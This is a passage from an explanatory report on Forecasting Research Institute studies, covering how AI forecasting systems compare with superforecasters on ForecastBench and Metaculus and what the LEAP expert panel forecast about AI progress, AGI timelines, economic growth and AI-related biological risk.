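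The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. This is no good reason to think that the two differ, but it doesn't show that they are equal. With few questions, even a real difference can easily produce a high p-value. If the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, a p-value of 0.41 puts the measured gap about a quarter of a standard error from zero, and a true gap of nearly two standard errors in either direction would also fit the data. To establish equality for practical purposes, FRI would need to choose in advance a gap too small to matter, then show that all plausible values of the true gap are smaller. FRI described the results as fitting parity better than outperformance.

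The August figures in the table come from Dominus. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3% to 75.6%, even though their forecasts date from July 2024. As more questions resolved, the average difficulty rose by 37%, which lowered the index for everyone, so only scores from the same day are comparable.

### Is it a fair contest?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that FRI was comparing AI systems that keep improving with people who had forecast once, two years earlier. It added that these people had little chance to update their forecasts and had worked largely alone, although teams of superforecasters do better than individuals. The group stage in 2024 partly answers the point about teamwork. But each question drew about eight superforecasters on average, and according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, also from Good Judgment, even the company's most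 basic projects use at least 16. FRI accepts the main objection. It warned in its July report that the comparison grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have published results by early December. Good Judgment expects the results of a similar round to become outdated too, and wants a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts.

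A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post complained of the opposite bias, because FRI had compared one model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. The complaint was reasonable for GPT-4.5 but less so for Cassi, which combines several models' forecasts. Since the median usually beats most individuals, a system that matches the superforecasters' median is probably better than a typical superforecaster.

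Dataset questions may favor machines, which can look up long data series and calculate how often something has happened. FRI acknowledges this, so it gave more weight to Cassi's lead on market questions, which often need judgment about one-off events. Good Judgment replied that some market questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

Murphy tested systems on 400 questions from two rounds in autumn 2025 and compared them with a simple formula that used no language model. The formula copied the market price on market questions and used historical frequencies on dataset questions. It had an overall index of 69.9%. Neither Cassi's system nor xAI's Grok 4.20 beat it by a statistically significant margin, though Grok did on dataset questions alone. Murphy's own system beat it by 3.4 points. The systems tested were older versions than the ones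 FRI ranked in July, but the results show how much of a good score can come from market prices and historical frequencies.

FRI itself discovered the most awkward problem, which Bastani and colleagues reported: some models just repeated the market prices they were given. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Good Judgment complained that the July report did not address whether the new leaders were doing the same.

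Dominus calculated how a forecaster would have scored on market questions in August 2026 by copying the market price. Submitting the price shown in the prompt would have given an index of 70.9%, and a forecaster who had been able to get the newer price on the day of the deadline would have scored 72.3%. Three-quarters of the leaderboard scored 70.9% or lower. Cassi scored 76.6% and the superforecasters 75.6%, so copying alone can't explain either score. Both had the market price as a starting point, and one superforecaster wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right." Dominus also cautions that luck is hard to rule out with 527 entries, and no one clearly beat the market after a correction for that many tests.

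### Metaculus's contests

Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids relying on old human forecasts by running contests in which professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a tiny margin compared with the variation between questions (two-sided p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Good Judgment's statement in July 2026 that the professionals had won every contest "by a large margin" was therefore already out of date.

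The professionals still looked better as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Adding more bots made the bot team worse, and all 274 together trailed the professionals by 12 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Summer Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

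ForecastBench and Metaculus have produced similar results despite their different designs. On yes-or-no questions that resolve fairly soon, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best groups of people. Neither contest provides much evidence about accuracy on questions that take decades to resolve.

### People working with AI

Good Judgment argues that superforecasters using AI will do better than either alone. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), led by Philipp Schoenegger and co-authored by Karger, was an early experiment on whether AI assistants improve people's forecasts. The researchers gave 991 people an AI assistant and asked them to forecast the answers to six questions. Some got a version of GPT-4 told to follow the habits of superforecasters. Others got the same model told to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened before. A control group got a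 weaker model that offered no numerical forecasts.

People with either version of GPT-4 were about 23% more accurate than the control group, even though one version was designed to give bad advice. Perhaps talking a question through helps even when the advice is poor, or perhaps people ignored the worst of it. Six questions are too few to show which, and one unusual question strongly affected the comparison between the two assistants. The experiment also didn't test whether a person with an assistant forecasts more accurately than the assistant alone, which matters more now that AI systems forecast so well by themselves.

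### Conditional and causal forecasts

Governments usually want to know what will happen if they do something. A conditional question asks for the probability of one event if another occurs, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. The first ForecastBench paper contained an early sign that AI systems did poorly on such questions. The researchers asked models for the probability that both of two events would happen, that neither would, and that only one or the other would. Dividing the probability of both by the probability of the first gives the conditional probability of the second. The best model on these questions, GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.130. The superforecasters had forecast the events only individually, but when the researchers multiplied those forecasts as if the events were unrelated, the score was better, at 0.076.

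Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with FRI staff, that FRI had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what the questions meant. The staff thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters in November 2026, but wouldn't guess how they compared with an average smart person. FRI is preparing a benchmark to measure this.

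Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show whether one event causes another, a problem Karger and Monrad met with mask orders. For example, a bad economy might help the Democrats win. One remedy is to include other possible causes, such as the state of the economy before the election, and see whether the forecast still depends on who wins. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask people about but feasible with AI. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knew of no study of how well it works.

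Such a study is difficult because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. FRI instead uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which players build rival nations. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play on from the same point many times. They can then count how often each result follows and compare the true effect of the change with an AI system's forecast. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but Alexander thinks the difference in difficulty between ordinary, conditional and causal questions might be similar in both.

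## Expert forecasts of AI progress and its effects

In June 2025 FRI began asking a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), new questions about AI roughly once a month, and it plans to continue for at least three years. Some questions concern 2040 and beyond, but others resolve within a year or two, so LEAP's early forecasts can already be compared with events. FRI launched the panel with a white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Connacher Murphy of FRI is the first of the paper's 23 authors, and Karger is the corresponding author.

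### Who answers, and how

At launch the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Of the experts, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. FRI wanted the people a policymaker would be likely to consult, so it invited researchers who were highly cited or had written top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, staff at AI companies and researchers at think tanks.

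Of the about 4,000 people on the four main recruitment lists, 280 completed a survey. Compared with everyone FRI first set out to recruit, participants were more likely to have ties to effective altruism (28% versus 14%) and less likely to work at a leading AI lab (8% versus 18%). FRI gives less weight to over-represented groups, which has hardly changed the results. But weighting corrects only for traits that FRI measured, and people with strong views about AI may have been more willing to respond.

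Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

For yes-or-no events, panellists give a probability, which FRI marks with the Brier score. For quantities they usually give three numbers, their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A 25th percentile of 9 means the forecaster sees a one-in-four chance that the result will be below 9. FRI scores each number separately. If the forecast is q, the outcome is x and τ is the percentile written as a fraction, the penalty is

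τ × (x − q) when the outcome is above the forecast

(1 − τ) × (q − x) when the outcome is below it

A forecast of the 25th percentile receives a penalty of 7.5 if it is 10 points too high and 2.5 if it is 10 points too low. Forecasters therefore do best by giving a number that they think the outcome has a 75% chance of exceeding. If no data can settle a question, FRI can ask the panel for its best estimate on the day, or use a method such as reciprocal scoring.

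Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and produced 1.7 million words in the first three surveys.

To combine the answers, FRI fits a curve to each expert's three numbers and averages the curves. It then divides the total spread into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' mean forecasts

In one LEAP question, experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18%, but the middle half of the experts' pooled probability distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Individual experts' own uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance, and disagreement between experts accounted for 47%. The split was almost even across all such questions, so a LEAP median leaves out both substantial disagreement between experts and substantial uncertainty within each expert's forecast.

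### What the panel expects

The public usually expected slower progress than experts and superforecasters, who agreed on most of the early questions. One exception was driverless cars, which the median expert expected to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%.

The eighth survey, held in April and May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines this as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

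- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts gave a 25% chance of it by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

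These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't. Someone who held the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 80% × 50% = 40%, and would reach 50% only some years later.

The same survey repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040. The question used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down.

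The ninth survey, in May and June, returned to the subject of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given a 12% chance without assuming rapid progress. LEAP's broader panel therefore seems less worried, although its experts came from different fields and FRI recruited them differently.

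Experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%.

The tenth survey, in June and July, covered the benefits of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. Experts expected life satisfaction to stay about the same either way.

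### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's white paper misreported one of its most quoted early results. The first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and finishes years of research in days, weeks or months. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The white paper reported the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance of that scenario happening.

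An invented example shows the difference. Suppose Dana thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of panellists to say so. If it doesn't, she expects 10% to call it rapid anyway. The average share she expects is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%

Eli is certain that progress will be moderate, but he thinks 24% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Dana also answers 24%, even though she believes there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If she had instead reported the single most likely share, she would have answered 10%.

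Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, compared the error to reading a candidate's predicted 55% vote share as a 55% chance of winning. One of the white paper's authors replied that FRI can score predictions of which scenario the panel will choose, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid, but accepted that the paper hadn't made this clear. By December 2, 2025, FRI had corrected the paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

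Karger replied to a critic that the point was useful but didn't greatly affect the report's results. That is fair for the main findings, since most of them rest on other questions. But the correction can't show how respondents understood the question, and some probably gave a probability. The later AGI question avoids this problem by asking directly for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree.

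Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed too much progress, since it included household robots that load dishwashers. The FRI author answered that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Part of that dispute is now over, because the slow scenario has scientific breakthroughs in 2030 still coming almost entirely from human-run labs, and AI had passed that point in mathematics by the autumn of 2026.

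### The forecasts against events

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compiled many of the comparisons below. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored his own forecasts as well as other people's.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by end of 2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | 40% |
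| Best FrontierMath score by end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR time horizon by end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by end of 2027 | Experts 10% | Happened in 2026 |
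| Share of work assisted by AI at end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, and LEAP asked about its three easier tiers. The 2025 result was higher than most experts' central forecasts but just inside the range that the median expert considered likely. Experts underestimated later progress by much more. The median expert had given only a one-in-four chance that AI would score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI did so more than four years before that date.

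METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes 80% of the time. The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecast could still be nearly right if progress then stalled, but most of the expected increase had already happened with more than seven months left.

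The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering $1 million for the solution to each. Only one had been solved when LEAP asked about them in August and September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. The experts' median forecast gave AI a 10% chance of solving or helping to solve another of the problems by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts. In September 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

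A 10% forecast for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. However, the question resolves as "no" unless there is a credible report of a solution from the Clay institute. If that report comes after the end of 2027, FRI's rules would give better scores to the forecasters who were wrong about whether the problem would be solved.

Experts gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count, on a similar technicality, because the company had already released the models.

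LEAP's panellists also underestimated AI's progress in programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on the LiveCodeBench Pro test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader objected that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, but between them they had solved three different problems. The jump from one to five therefore exaggerates how much AI as a whole had improved, although the experts' forecast for 2030 had still come true about five years early.

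Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd reported in October 2026 that AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most others had expected. The median expert in LEAP expected jobs in a sample of white-collar occupations to grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued.

### Why the forecasts were slow

Out-of-date information explains a little. FRI told panellists that the best FrontierMath score was 19%, the figure from April 2025. By August, Google's Gemini 2.5 had reached 29%, nearly the level the experts expected at the end of the year. But that ten-point difference is too small to account for a forecast of 75% in 2030.

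Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and a year later nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. So he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also says he misinterpreted benchmark scores, because a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling and suggests a later rise from 10% to 20%, not to 12%. In the panel's written reasons, some forecasters thought the fastest progress on FrontierMath was over, while others argued that scores usually climb faster as they approach 50%.

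Many panellists also distrusted predictions from AI companies. In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within 18 months. Optimists on the panel often cited this, while sceptics ignored or dismissed it. AI solved that problem, Navier–Stokes, 20 months later, though the solution came from OpenAI. Todd suggests that company leaders' six-month predictions have tended to come true in six to 18 months. Elon Musk's December 2024 prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 is one exception.

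Todd ranks superforecasters, along with the public, among the groups that expect the slowest AI progress. LEAP's results are less clear. Superforecasters gave roughly the same answers as experts on FrontierMath and the Millennium problems. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. They expected slower progress than the experts on driverless cars, but that question hasn't resolved.

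A good method can still miss, because events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. If they never happen, the forecaster's probabilities are too high. The five misses in the table also aren't independent. If AI as a whole improves faster than expected, forecasts of its mathematics, revenue and use at work will all tend to be too low, so the misses may amount to one piece of bad luck. But participants in the 2022 tournament had already underestimated AI on the Mathematical Olympiad and three other tests, and bias is more likely when two surveys three years apart are wrong in the same direction.

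The timing of the scorecard may exaggerate that bias. If by 2026 AI reaches the level forecast for 2030, the forecast is already known to be too slow, but a forecast that is too fast can't be proved wrong until 2030. Questions whose dates have passed, such as the two for the end of 2025, give the fairest evidence, and on those the panel's forecasts were too slow by smaller amounts.

The misses also don't directly show that 2050 is too late a forecast for AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found in another survey that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But it pointed out that someone can expect high scores and still expect human-level AI to take decades, if they think the tests measure the wrong things. The misses are a strong reason to move the AGI date earlier for forecasters who base it on benchmark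 scores, and a weaker one for those who think the tests measure the wrong things.

### Effects on the economy

Karger worked with Otto Kuusela of FRI and a group of economists on *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much AI would change the economy. In a blog summary, Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that the study surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and asked about the next 5 and 25 years.

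The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. Yet *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that their median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predict 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Growing at 2.5% instead of 1.7% for 25 years would make the economy about 22% larger, but 2.5% is far below the explosive growth that some AI leaders describe. Respondents also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall slightly, by about as much as one would expect from an ageing population.

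The researchers also asked for forecasts that assumed particular speeds of AI progress, including a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses people at many tasks. This let them separate two possible reasons for disagreement about economic growth. Experts may differ on how likely rapid progress is, or on how much it would affect the economy.

Suppose two economists both think rapid AI progress would add one percentage point to growth, but one gives such progress a 20% chance and the other 40%. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. Now suppose both give it a 30% chance, but one thinks it would add half a point and the other four points. Their forecasts differ by just over one point. Karger and Kuusela's team found mostly the second kind of disagreement. The experts differed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

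If so, learning that AI has improved faster than expected won't settle the argument about growth, because economists who predicted the same progress could still disagree about its economic effects. LEAP's tenth survey, which used a different panel, gives an idea of the typical view. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than double their recent rate, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%.

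Experts strongly preferred targeted measures such as retraining workers. The public supported these measures but also favored a universal basic income and a government job guarantee.

### AI and biological risk

FRI has also studied how particular AI abilities would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. Karger was one of its 13 authors. Participants estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming that language models had reached certain levels of ability.

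The median expert first estimated the risk at 0.3% a year, but at 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. A constant risk of 0.3% would mean about one such epidemic every 330 years, compared with about one every 67 years at 1.5%.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the study appeared in July 2025. The experts' higher estimate, which assumed that AI had reached this level, was therefore already the more relevant one. They thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genes could undo most of the increase, bringing the median estimate back down to 0.4%.

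In 2025 Active Site ran a randomised trial to measure how much access to language models helps novices in a real laboratory, which test scores don't show. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked people to predict the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that this time the forecasters overestimated how well novices with AI would do, and that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

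The forecasters' estimates also moved much closer together, which had not happened during four months of debate in the 2022 tournament. They saw one another's estimates as well as the trial's results, so the results may explain only part of the change.
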